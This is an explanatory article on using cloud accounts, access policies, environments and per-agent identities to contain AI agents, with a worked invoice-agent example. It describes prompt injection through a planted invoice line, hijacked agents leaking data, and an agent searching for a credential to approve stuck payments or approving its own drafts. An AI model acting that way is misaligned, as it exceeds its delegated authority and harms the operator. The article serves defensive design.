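# Cloud accounts, access policies and separate environments as security boundaries for AI agents

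## What separates an AI agent from the systems around it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and credentials, so that its outputs become actions on real systems. An agent's wrong output can delete a file or send a message before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until a person acts on it. Many organisations run their agents on infrastructure rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These providers already controlled which programs could access which data, mainly through accounts and access policies that engineers had built for people and ordinary software. How well these controls contain an agent depends on where a check can sit between the model's output and the system that the output changes.

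### From text to action

A language model produces text. To let it use tools, a developer gives it a list of operations and the arguments each one takes, and the model can then respond with a structured request for one of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's program reads the request, carries out the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the result to the model as text. The program repeats these steps until the model responds without requesting another operation.

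Suppose the model asks to record a payment of £400 to a supplier. The program turns this into a request to a cloud database and signs it with a credential, a secret that proves which identity is making the request. The provider's access control checks the request before it reaches the database. On AWS, the service that does this is Identity and Access Management (IAM). AWS's *How IAM works* lists what IAM considers: the action, the resource, the identity behind the credential and that identity's policies, surrounding data such as the network address and the time, and details of the resource such as a table's name. IAM denies requests by default unless a policy allows the action, and an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides that permission. There are exceptions for some services, which accept certain anonymous requests, and for the root user, the identity created with the account.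 The root user can generally do anything to the account's resources, so an agent should never have root credentials.

IAM does not receive the model's reasons for making a request. A request to delete a table reaches IAM in the same form whether the model misread its instructions, followed them correctly or followed a stranger's instructions instead. IAM applies the same rule each time, so it denies a forbidden request regardless of what the model treats as true or permitted.

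An instruction in the prompt, such as "Never delete a table", is just one piece of the text that shapes the model's next output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains this weakness in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must behave correctly because everything else relies on it. In conventional systems it consists of deterministic components such as the hardware and the core of the operating system. A model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so training it never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input. If a safeguard blocks 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can still search for wording that gets through.

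AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* concludes that organisations should enforce limits outside the model's reasoning, and claims that manipulating the model cannot bypass those limits. AWS sells products that enforce them, and the claim is true only in a narrow sense. Manipulating the model cannot expand the agent's permissions, but it can direct how the agent uses all the permissions it already has. The limits also do not help if the policy is too permissive or does not cover the route a call takes. Prompts and training still have some value because they make bad requests rarer. Christodorescu and colleagues consider hardening a single component worthwhile but rarely sufficient.

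Where the tool runs also matters. With an ordinary tool, the model receives only a description of the operation and, later, its result, so the program can hold the credential without exposing it to the model. A shell tool removes that protection because it runs whatever command the model writes, including one that prints any credential the shell can read. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, without involving the developer's program, so checks inside that program don't cover those calls.

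### The parts of the boundary

Any identity that can make a request to a cloud service is a principal, whether it belongs to a person, a program or an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and thus as "the unit of accountability". If two agents share one principal, an access log that records only the principal doesn't show which agent made a request.

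A role is an identity with set permissions that a principal assumes for a limited time. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role has no password or long-term key of its own, and whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials. In AWS, a policy is a document that defines permissions once an administrator attaches it to an identity or a resource.

Roles and resources sit inside an account, the provider's basic container for resources and permissions. Azure's counterpart is the subscription, and Google Cloud's is the project. AWS treats the account as its foundational security boundary, which it can be because no access is possible between accounts by default, according to AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure*. An environment is a separate copy of a system for one stage of its life, such as development, evaluation or production. In the example in AWS's *Basic organization*, one workload has separate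 development, test and production accounts, but two environments can also share an account, separated only by policies. A landing zone is a prepared arrangement of many accounts with shared logging, networking, identity and policy, which AWS's *Landing zone* describes as a starting point for deploying applications.

A hypothetical company runs four agents. Its invoice agent reads supplier invoices and drafts payments, but only a person in the finance department, under a different role, may approve them. This split follows AWS's recommendation that a human make the final decision where an agent's action could initiate a financial transaction. The company keeps three environments (development, evaluation and production) and gives each agent its own datastore in each, meaning the files and tables that the agent works on, for a total of twelve datastores. A large firm would have far more of everything.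 Within one environment, the invoice agent needs to read the files under one storage prefix (the leading part of a file's name, which works much like a folder) and write draft payments to one table.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anyone could prove a system secure, because a builder would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat of unauthorised use. Their paper instead offers eight design principles. One, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Another principle is to deny access unless it has been permitted, as IAM does by default. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission,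 something legitimate fails and people notice, whereas normal use may never reveal a forgotten prohibition.

Under least privilege, the invoice agent gets two permissions in its own datastore and none in the other eleven. If the company had instead given all four agents one shared credential for everything, each agent's blast radius (everything its identity could read, change or destroy if the agent misbehaved or an attacker took it over) would cover all twelve datastores.

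The principle is harder to apply when the job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, which requires a different set of privileges. Nobody could have written either policy beforehand, because the job is defined by a request in ordinary language rather than a fixed program that could be examined. The invoice agent is an easier case because its job is narrow and repetitive, so an administrator can write its policy once.

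A program can be made to use even a well-chosen privilege for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff let a compiler, the program that translates users' code, write files in its home directory so that it could collect statistics on which language features people used. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one user who had learned that file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

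The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did, and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. He rejected the idea of having the compiler check file names, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not supply it as the output file.

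Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. For example, a supplier might hide a line in an invoice that tells the agent to draft a second payment to another bank account. The supplier has no right to create drafts, but the agent does, and the request that reaches the database carries the agent's valid credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that the party that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. A valid credential therefore does not show whether the right person authorised this particular action.

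Hardy's remedy only partly carries over. The compiler's programmer knew whose authority each file write should use and lacked only a way to express it. A model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice's text in one context, and according to Christodorescu and colleagues, current agent systems have no good way to assess where an instruction came from. Banning agents from following anything in outside material would not work, because tool documentation is also outside material and should change what the agent does. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, propose a more usable principle, that information can influence a decision without granting authority. An invoice should determine the amount in the draft but have no effect on which tables the agent can write to. An access policy can restrict the tables, but it cannot check whether the amount is honest.

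### Four cases for the invoice agent

The simplest failure is a mistake, such as reading £1,000 as £10,000, or requesting the deletion of a whole table when asked to remove duplicate drafts. AWS stresses in its principles that an agent can carry out an unintended action before a human can intervene, and that it might not recognise an ambiguity that would make a person pause. The database service refuses the deletion because the agent's role does not include it, but accepts the £10,000 draft because it is a well-formed write to the permitted table. The person who approves payments, or a check on the amount, has to catch that error.

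When prompt injection hijacks the agent, an outsider chooses the requests but has to work through the model and its tools. A rule in the prompt protects less against this than against a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that safeguards against accidents are useful, but that those someone can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". The service's limits still hold. A hijacked invoice agent with only its two permissions cannot use them to read another agent's datastore or approve a payment. It can still draft a payment to the wrong bank account, and it can leak the invoices under its prefix if it has anywhere to send them.

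Even without an attacker, an agent can overstep by using unauthorised means to complete its assigned task. Suppose the operator asks it to get every invoice paid by Friday, but the drafts are stuck awaiting approval. The agent might search the machine for a credential that can approve them. A filter that scans invoices for malicious text would find nothing, because there is none, and if the search succeeds, the operator sees a cleared backlog. Zhou and Zhang warn that completing a task does not by itself show that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. This behaviour probably tests a boundary harder than mistakes do, because an agent that tries one route after another will tend to find any gap in the policies, while a mistake hits one only by chance.

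Lastly, an outsider may use the agent's credentials without going through the agent. If a key leaks into a log file, whoever finds it can send requests straight to the cloud service, bypassing the prompt, the model's training and any check in the tool program. Only the service's own controls still apply. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against long-lived credentials for this reason and recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, along with conditions such as which network a request comes from. Someone who steals the invoice agent's temporary credentials would then have its two permissions for an hour at most.

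Permissions alone do not prevent data leaks. An agent that may read invoices and has an open internet connection can post their contents anywhere without making a request that IAM would refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word confinement for the missing protection, which lets a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An engineer can work out what an agent could damage without predicting what the model will do. This requires knowing which credentials the agent can obtain (including any within reach on the machine where it runs), what those credentials permit, and what the agent can reach over the network.

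## Dividing agents and environments among cloud accounts

The invoice agent's two permissions restrict it to one datastore only while its policy is correct, and policies tend to loosen. When an agent fails with an access-denied error, an engineer may widen its role until the error stops. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists this habit among the common problems with agents, because permissions build up steadily and no single review catches the buildup. Putting agents in separate accounts limits the damage, since a role with every permission in its own account still has none in another until someone grants it access there.

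A company could instead keep everything in one account and separate the environments with private networks, tags or policies on each resource. AWS's *SEC03-BP05 Define permission guardrails for your organization* lists this as an anti-pattern. Inside one account, a forgotten restriction can let a development agent read production data. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured denying access by default because errors of this kind can go unnoticed.

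### Accounts that agents should stay out of

AWS calls a company's linked accounts an organization. The account that creates the organization is its management account, and the others are member accounts. Administrators use the management account to create and remove member accounts and to apply policies across them, according to AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*. The service control policy (SCP), AWS's main tool for capping permissions across a company, limits what principals in member accounts can do but grants no permissions. SCPs have no effect in the management account. Resource control policies, which cap access to resources, do not apply to resources there either, according to AWS's *Org Management account*.

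An agent in the management account would therefore lack the outer limits that apply in every other account. If its own policy were too broad, it could do much more damage than in a member account, because administrator access to the management account gives privileges over the whole organization. AWS's *Design principles for your multi-account strategy* advises companies to run no workloads in the management account and to keep only the data that must be there.

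Few agents have a good reason to use the management account. An agent that manages a security service across all accounts can run in a member account, because AWS lets a company register a member account as the "delegated administrator" for many services, and AWS still applies service control policies to that account. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* suggests a read-only role in the management account for people who review bills, but for an agent that looks for savings, it would be safer to export the billing data to a member account.

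The log archive account holds copies of every account's audit, configuration and operational logs, including records of requests to AWS services. AWS's *Security OU and accounts* strongly recommends running no workloads in it, even ones that process the logs. An agent with write access to the archive could alter the record of its own actions. Read access is also a risk, because the archive combines data from accounts that the company deliberately separated. If the agents' programs log their prompts, the archive will contain the text of invoices. An agent that summarises incidents should run in another account and read the logs it needs through a read-only role.

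The security tooling account runs the services that detect signs of attack and the automated workflows that respond to them. Security staff can also use it for view-only access to every other account, which in AWS's usage means seeing the settings of resources but not the data inside them. A hijacked agent with that access could map the whole organization, and with administrative rights it could switch off detection or use the response workflows to attack healthy systems. A security team that wants an agent to sort alerts can run it in another account and send it copies of the alerts.

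The shared services account holds resources that many teams use. In AWS's general layout, these include staff directories and messaging. AWS's *AgentOps* (2026), a guide to running agents in production, adds container images (packaged programs ready to run), the files that deployment pipelines produce, stored secrets, and central monitoring and authentication. A separate network account handles traffic between the company's applications and the internet. Agents depend on both accounts but do not need to run in either.

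According to the guide, the AWS team at first also put its model gateway, the service through which agents call language models, in shared services. It later moved the gateway into the application accounts because it had trouble telling which costs came from which agent. The move also means that a fault in one gateway no longer affects every agent.

### Where the agents and their data go

Agents belong in workload accounts. *AgentOps* gives each line of business or application team separate accounts for development, pre-production and production, and adds separate accounts for data. Pre-production corresponds to what the hypothetical company calls evaluation.

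In the development account, engineers change prompts and tools and try the results. They need wide permissions, which is a good reason to give this account invented invoices rather than real ones. The evaluation account runs a candidate version as if it were live. The tests AWS describes for this stage include checking whether a user's identity and permissions carry through correctly when one agent calls another. Testers and experts in the business then approve the version for production, the only account of the three with real invoices and a connection to the real payment system.

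AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, lets a developer label different versions of one agent by stage, such as DEV or PROD. The labels are convenient for releasing a version or going back to an earlier one, but they do not create an account boundary between versions in the same account.

AWS's guidance on backups is inconsistent. The table of accounts in its security reference architecture puts them in the log archive account, while AWS's *Configuring account structure and OUs* lists a separate backup account. A separate account is better for a company that uses agents, because staff who read logs do not need copies of the payments database, and an agent that destroys the production data should not be able to reach the backups.

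An agent can share an account with the data it uses or run in a separate one. The AI part of the reference architecture, which AWS (2026) published in February, recommends separate accounts. In AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock*, a "Generative AI account" hosts the models and agents, and the business application has its own account. AWS argues that this restricts access to sensitive data in the AI environment and limits the effect of an adverse event. The invoice agent would run in the AI account, and the payments table would stay in the finance application's account. However, all four of the company's agents would then share the AI account, and only their roles would keep them apart. *AgentOps* instead shows the agents and the application's data together in a line-of-business account, which separates lines of business but does not separate agents from data.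 The hypothetical company follows this pattern and keeps each datastore in the same account as its agent.

An organizational unit (OU) is a group of accounts that lets an administrator apply a policy to all of them at once. AWS puts the log archive and security tooling accounts in a Security OU, the network and shared services accounts in an Infrastructure OU, and the agents' accounts in a Workloads OU with separate branches for production and everything else. It advises grouping accounts by the controls they need rather than by the company's reporting lines, and keeping the tree shallow, although it can be five levels deep. A Policy Staging OU lets administrators test a policy before applying it widely, and an Exceptions OU holds workloads that cannot meet the usual rules.

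In May 2026, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs that a company can attach at each level from 5 to 10 and doubled their maximum size to 10,240 characters. A company now has less reason to add a level to the tree just to fit more rules. One rule that belongs at the top stops member accounts from leaving the organization or closing themselves. AWS recommends this rule, and it matters for agents because the organization's SCPs stop applying to an account that leaves.

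### Counting the exposed datastores

Suppose every agent's role at the hypothetical company is too broad and permits everything in its own account, but nobody has granted access between accounts. The number of datastores a misbehaving agent can reach then depends only on how many of the twelve are in its account.

| Layout | Datastores one agent can reach | Production datastores a production agent can reach | Production datastores a development agent can reach |
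|---|---|---|---|
| One account for everything | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| One account per environment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One account per agent, with its three environments together | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One account per agent per environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If four agents and three environments share one cloud account, the exposure is 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of agent and environment. A separate account for each environment reduces the exposure per account to four, and a separate account for each agent reduces it to three.

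Dividing by environment alone reduces the datastores an agent can reach from twelve to four, but for a production agent those four are all the production datastores. This protects live data from experiments, but it doesn't protect one production agent's data from another. Dividing by agent alone reduces the count to three, but it lets a half-finished development version of the invoice agent reach real invoices. Most companies that can use only one division should probably divide by environment, because development combines untested prompts with wide permissions.

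These are worst-case figures. If every role had only the permissions it needed, an agent would reach just one datastore in each of the four layouts. Account separation therefore helps mainly when a policy is wrong, and its value depends on how often that happens. The figures also count every datastore equally, although losing the live payments table would do far more harm than losing a table of invented invoices.

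### How finely to divide

If the hypothetical company gives each agent its own account in each environment, it needs twelve workload accounts. Management, log archive, security, shared services, network and backup accounts bring the total to eighteen. According to AWS's *Request a quota increase*, an organization can have ten accounts by default, and sometimes fewer if it is new, so the company would have to ask for more. Dividing only by environment would take nine accounts in total, which is within the default limit of ten.

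Every additional account also needs its own copy of certain roles. AWS recommends an emergency role in each account for use when normal sign-in fails, a view-only role for security staff in many cases, and a set of roles for deployment and monitoring. Counting one role of each kind, twelve workload accounts need thirty-six copies. A platform team can produce the copies from a template, but it must still notice when one no longer matches the rest, and an error in the template reaches every account at once.

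Dividing agents among more accounts has benefits besides containment. AWS sets many quotas and request-rate limits per account, so a development agent stuck in a retry loop uses up its own account's allowance rather than production's. Separate accounts also show what each agent costs.

A compromise is to divide by environment and then give a separate production account to any agent that could do serious harm. This fits *Design principles for your multi-account strategy*, which recommends keeping one workload, or a small set of closely related ones, in each production account and suggests separating workloads with different owners. If the company moved only the invoice agent's production version into its own account, a broad role there would expose one datastore, and a broad role in the remaining production account would expose three. The company would then need four workload accounts and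 ten accounts overall, which is the default limit. For a small company, this seems a better trade-off than twelve workload accounts.

#### One account per customer

If the company sells its invoice agent to 200 other businesses, each with its own production datastore, a broad role in a shared account exposes all 200 datastores. Giving each customer a separate account reduces that to one, but requires 200 sets of roles, network settings and deployments. AWS's *Focus area 3* argues for sharing because it avoids duplicated infrastructure, lets new customers start sooner and keeps policy in one place. In a shared account, identity and access rules have to keep the customers apart.

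Suppliers call these approaches the silo model, in which each customer has dedicated resources, and the pool model, in which customers share them. AWS's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore* applies both to agents and names a third model, called bridge. On AgentCore, AWS can run each session of a pooled agent in its own small virtual machine, so that one customer's session does not share memory or running programs with another's. This helps protect other customers from a session that tampers with the machine it runs on, but if every session uses a role that can read all 200 datastores, a hijacked session can still read another customer's invoices. A pooled agent therefore needs its credentials narrowed to one customer at the start of each session.

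A customer may also call the shared agent from its own AWS account. AWS then requires both accounts to grant permission, which controls who can call the agent but not what the agent can read once running. Separate accounts for each customer make the most sense when there are few customers and each has a great deal to lose, or when a contract requires them.

#### One account per evaluation run

AWS's quotas make it impractical to use a new account for every evaluation run at scale, although this would be the cleanest test environment because nothing left over from one run could affect the next. A company can create only five accounts at the same time. In any 30 days, it can close at most 250 accounts or 20% of its member accounts, whichever is higher, up to a ceiling of 1,000. In an organization of up to 1,250 accounts, the limit is 250, so closing the accounts from a 1,000-run evaluation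 would take about three months.

AWS also requires a company to wait seven days after creating an account before removing it from the organization. The same quota table still lists a smaller limit on closures, 10 accounts or 10% of the total, so a team planning to work this way should check its own limit first.

A team could keep a pool of evaluation accounts and clean each one between runs. Isolation would then depend partly on the cleaning, because a leftover credential or changed policy would carry over to the next run. For most evaluations, it is more realistic to use one account that holds nothing valuable and give each run a disposable machine inside it. A separate account per run is worthwhile when the agent under test has to create roles or change policies, because those changes apply to the account and would remain after the machine is deleted.

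### What separate accounts still share

A company with twelve isolated accounts still has to install software in all of them. It usually does this through a deployment pipeline, a set of programs that builds approved code and installs it. The pipeline needs a role in each account. AWS's *IAM resources* notes that companies typically set up these roles when they create an account, and can copy them to many accounts automatically.

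Suppose that all twelve accounts trust one deployment role in the shared services account, and that this role can change databases and policies. Anyone who controls the role can enter all twelve accounts. Each contains one datastore, so the exposure is 12 × 1 = 12, the same as with a single shared account. Separating the accounts therefore gives no protection against someone who takes over the deployment pipeline.

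A deployment role that cannot read the datastores directly can still reach any data an agent can read if it can replace that agent's code, because the new code runs with the agent's permissions. An agent may also be able to trigger a deployment without stealing the deployment credential. In the *AgentOps* design, merging a change into the main branch triggers deployment to pre-production, so a coding agent with permission to merge can get its code running in a second account without further approval. People still have to approve the step to production.

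Separate deployment roles bring the number of exposed datastores back down to four with one role per environment, or to one with one role per account. This works only if no single machine can assume all the roles. A build server that can assume twelve narrow roles in turn is as dangerous as one with a single broad role.

The management account is connected to every other account by design. AWS recommends placing an emergency ("break glass") role in every account, which certain users in the management account can assume and which has to work even where an SCP would normally block the action. Those users can therefore reach the same twelve datastores as the deployment role. The protection is a procedure in which one trusted person typically holds the password and another holds the hardware key, so an agent that found the password in a file would still lack the key.

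Staff normally sign in to all the accounts through one identity provider, the system that stores employees' logins and group memberships. AWS favours this because it avoids long-lived keys and separate users in each account. It also suggests creating groups in the identity provider that grant access to particular accounts, and adding a person to a group in an emergency. Suppose the company's IT support agent can edit group membership so that it can help new employees. The agent has no AWS permissions, so a review of the twelve accounts would not find it, but it could add a user to the group that administers production. An assessment of an agent's reach therefore has to cover the systems that grant access as well as the agent's current access.

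Networks can connect accounts in ways that access policies do not cover. Peering connects two private networks so that machines in one can contact machines in the other. IAM checks requests to AWS services, but a database that accepts an ordinary password over the network may not use IAM at all. If the development and production networks are peered, the account boundary does not stop an agent in development that finds such a password from logging in to a production database. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends opening only the routes that agents need, and warns that network restrictions are not enough because they do not establish the caller's identity. The service receiving the request should check that too.

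If all twelve accounts run container images from one registry, anyone who can replace an image there can get code into every account that later installs it. AWS's registry for agents and tools requires approval before an entry becomes visible across the company. This helps, but every account then relies on the same approval. Shared memory raises a similar problem. *AgentOps* shows a fraud agent and a claims agent that each have their own memory and also read user details from a common one. If an attacker's instructions get into the common memory through one agent, the other may read them too, even though neither can access the other's own data.

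Finally, people deliberately grant access between accounts, and they can grant too much. An agent may have to query a database that belongs to another team. In AWS's *Connect Amazon Bedrock AgentCore to cross-account knowledge bases*, the agent's tool assumes a role in the account that holds the data, and that role gives access only to that database. AWS also supports a policy on the resource that admits any principal in the company's organization, which is easier to set up but broader. The caller's own account still has to allow the request, but an overly broad role already does. One such policy on the production invoice store would open it to every over-permissioned agent in the company, including those in development.

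### The same layout on Azure and Google Cloud

All three providers arrange their basic containers in a tree, and a company can build much the same layout on each. The important difference is whether permissions granted at one level of the tree also apply to the levels below it.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the tree | Organization | Microsoft Entra tenant | Organization |
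| Grouping | Organizational unit | Management group | Folder |
| Basic container | Account | Subscription | Project |
| Can an administrator grant access to a whole group at once? | No, policies on the group only restrict | Yes | Yes |

On AWS, service control policies and resource control policies only take permissions away, so an administrator cannot give an agent access to every account in an organizational unit by attaching a policy to that unit. Access to another account requires a grant in that account and usually a matching permission on the caller's side.

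Google Cloud also denies access by default, but a resource inherits permissions from every level above it, so one grant on a folder covers every project inside. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* says folders can serve as isolation boundaries between projects, which holds only while nobody grants a role above those folders. Suppose the hypothetical company has twelve projects, each with one datastore, in three folders, one per environment. A broad role granted on one project exposes one datastore. The same role exposes four if an administrator grants it on the production folder, and twelve if they grant it on the organization. A diagram of the projects would look the same in all three cases.

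In Google Cloud, an administrator can attach a deny policy to a project, a folder or the whole organization, and Google Cloud checks it before any policy that allows access. The company could deny sensitive permissions to development agents across the production folder, so that a careless grant at a higher level would not give them those permissions. The log archive would be a project that receives logs from the whole organization. Firewall rules can also apply to a folder or the organization.

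Azure resembles Google Cloud in that a role an administrator assigns on a management group applies to all the subscriptions under it. Azure's subscriptions also share a directory of identities, the Entra tenant, whereas each AWS account has its own roles. An agent's identity starts with no role in any subscription, but because the directory is shared, one role assignment is enough to give it access.

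Microsoft's guidance divides a landing zone into a platform part, which holds central governance, security and shared resources, and workload parts, where teams run their applications. Most companies should have only one platform landing zone per tenant, according to *What Is an Azure Landing Zone?*, a summary of that guidance by the consultancy Centric DXB. The security and shared services accounts correspond to platform subscriptions, and the development, evaluation and production accounts correspond to workload subscriptions.

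Microsoft describes a central zone of isolated subscriptions for AI models and agents, which applications reach over private connections. This is close to AWS's Generative AI account and has the same drawback: agents for different purposes are kept together. Microsoft also describes "subscription vending", which sets up each new subscription with its network position, policies and role assignments already in place. This makes it easier to divide agents among more subscriptions, though a broad role assignment in the standard set would appear in every new subscription.

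Neither Azure nor Google Cloud has an exact counterpart to AWS's management account. Administrators at the top of the resource hierarchy have comparable power, because they can give themselves or others access to everything below. A company that moves its layout from AWS should therefore keep agents out of those administrative roles. It should also check every role assigned above the subscription or project level before it assumes that an agent can reach only one subscription or project.

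## Giving each agent its own identity and temporary credentials

Account boundaries apply to the identity behind a request, so they contain the invoice agent only while it uses an identity that can't access other accounts. If a finance manager starts the agent under her own login, and that login can reach six accounts and approve payments, the agent can do both too.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends running an agent under an identity that no person uses and giving that identity only the permissions its tasks need. These are separate steps, though companies often treat them as one. If a company creates a new role for its invoice agent and copies the manager's policies onto it, the logs will distinguish the agent from the manager, but the agent will still be able to approve payments.

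### Four layers of identity

AWS divides an agent's identity into four layers. The agent identity is the agent's entry in a directory, which AgentCore calls a workload identity. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, it stays the same whether the agent uses an AWS role, an API key or an OAuth token, which an outside service issues so that a program can act for a user without the user's password. The service identity is the role that the agent's program runs under when it calls AWS services. The transaction identity is the temporary credential for one task, with the labels and limits the program requested. If the agent is working for a person, the user identity describes that person through claims, which are statements inside a signed token.

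| Layer | For the invoice agent | What to restrict there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its directory entry | Which stored tokens it can fetch |
| Service | The role its program runs under | The services and actions it may ever use |
| Transaction | The session for one invoice | The files, table, time and network for this task |
| User | None, because invoices arrive without a user's request | What a particular person may see or change |

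The role has to cover every invoice, so if the company buys from 300 suppliers, the role needs access to the files of all 300. The session for one invoice needs only one supplier's files, and limiting it to those greatly reduces what a hijacked run can read. But the program has to request the right limits every time, so the role's own limits still matter when the program has a bug.

Each role also needs a trust policy, which is AWS's term for the rules on who can assume it. Suppose the role for approving payments trusts the whole production account, and the invoice agent's role includes permission to assume other roles. The agent could then switch to the approval role and approve its own draft. AWS recommends trust policies that exclude agents, along with a service control policy that stops any principal tagged as an agent from assuming a role tagged for people. It also recommends a dedicated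 role for each type of agent, so their log entries stay separate.

### One draft payment, from invoice to log entry

Suppose a supplier's invoice for £400 arrives. The production version of the agent runs on AgentCore, where the company has registered the agent's workload identity. No employee requested this work, so the program uses the call that AWS's *GetWorkloadAccessToken* describes for agents not acting on behalf of a user. The token it receives identifies the agent to AgentCore's store of credentials for outside services, such as an accounting service. The token does not give access to the payments table, which accepts only AWS credentials.

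To get temporary credentials, the program starts from its execution role, which is the service identity. This role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and AWS notes that the runtime's settings cannot narrow them for a single invocation. AWS suggests using the execution role for basics such as writing logs, and for assuming a second role that has access to the data. The program assumes the second role through AssumeRole, an operation of AWS's Security Token Service. It requests a 15-minute session with a name such as "invoice-run-8841", and includes session tags and a session policy that limits the session's permissions to this task.

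Session tags are labels that IAM can check against the conditions in a policy. If the program tags a session with the supplier's number, a policy can allow the session to read only files with the same number, so one role can serve all 300 suppliers. AWS allows up to 50 tags per session, each with a single value, and by default they do not carry over if the session assumes another role. Because the program chooses the tags, copying the supplier's number from the model's output could let a line injected into the invoice select another supplier's files. The program should take the number from the folder where the invoice arrived.

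The Security Token Service returns a temporary credential made up of a key ID, a secret key and a session token. The program uses this credential to sign its request to write the draft. IAM checks the request, and the database stores the draft.

CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, can record both the role assumption and the write. The first entry includes the session name and tags. The second includes the role, the session name and the ID of the temporary key. An investigator who finds a strange draft can match the session names to learn which run created it. CloudTrail records the write only if the company has turned on logging for data events, which are operations on the contents of tables and files. Tags do not reliably appear in later entries, so AWS advises filtering the log by the agent's role name and using tags as a secondary filter.

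The program can also set a source identity, a short text identifying who or what is behind the session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that this value cannot change during the session and persists if the session assumes another role, even though the new session can have a different name. AWS does not check that the value is true, so the trust policy should accept only this agent's value. Otherwise, a faulty program's actions could be logged under another agent's identity.

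### The agent's own rights or the user's

The invoice agent can use its own identity because it does the same job no matter who reads the result. Choosing an identity is harder when many people use one agent. Suppose the company's IT support agent answers employees' questions from 500 support tickets, and one employee can read only 12 of them.

If an agent uses only its own identity, its role has to let it read all 500 tickets in the database. Suppose an employee asks what her manager has requested lately, and the agent shows her a ticket asking IT to close her account on Friday. The database allows the read because the agent's role permits it. The log correctly attributes the request to the agent, and the agent has fewer rights than an administrator would, but it has still shown the employee information that only her manager should see.

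If the agent instead acts with the employee's rights, the ticket service returns only her 12 tickets. But when an administrator starts the same agent, it can do everything the administrator can. In a survey by the access-management company Delinea, IT leaders said they used a person's existing permissions to limit an agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* points out that these permissions may include years of accumulated privileges unrelated to the agent's task.

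Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers and found that 96% thought people's identities had access far beyond what their roles required. The company sells identity security, and the survey collected opinions rather than measuring permissions. Still, inherited access is a weakness of delegation, because an agent trying to complete its task might use an old permission that the person never uses, such as one to delete a database.

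A company can combine the two approaches. In AgentCore, the agent's program submits the user's signed token and receives a new token that identifies both the agent and the user. The agent never takes over the user's credentials. AWS also describes a custom version built on Cognito, its service for signing users in to applications. In this version, one field names the agent and another names the person it acts for.

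The ticket service can then allow only what both the user and the agent may do. The employee can see only 12 tickets through the agent. An administrator who can read all 500 tickets and edit staff groups could use the agent to read the tickets, but not to edit groups if the agent lacks that permission. This is probably the best arrangement for an agent with many users, as long as the ticket service checks the user's part of the token. If it checks only the agent's part, the employee can see all 500 tickets again.

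To identify the user, AgentCore accepts either a signed token or a plain user ID in a request header. AWS says it checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry, but relies on the calling program to supply the right ID in the header. A program that uses the header and confuses two users could therefore fetch the wrong user's credentials. AWS recommends the signed token for production where the company has an identity provider.

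The invoice agent should keep its own identity even when someone in finance starts it by hand. If it ran with the user's full rights, it could approve its own drafts whenever an approver started it. The program could put the person's name in the source identity, so that the log shows who started the run but the agent doesn't get that person's rights.

### Where to keep the credential

In the example above, the program holds the temporary credential in its own memory, where the model cannot read it unless the agent also has a shell. A hijacked agent with a shell could print the credential. It could also call AssumeRole itself without the session policy and get all of the second role's permissions.

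One remedy is to run the tools in a separate process. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs tools through servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Each MCP server runs in its own container with separate files and processes. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, never to the one that runs the agent. Each agent instance serves one user and one task, and receives its own certificate when it starts. By default, the platform stops an instance after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity.

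Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials on this platform. They are affiliated with the company that makes it, and they support the claim by describing the design and comparing features, not by testing attacks. The agent still calls its tools over a network connection inside the machine, so a tool that included its key in an error message would give the key to the agent.

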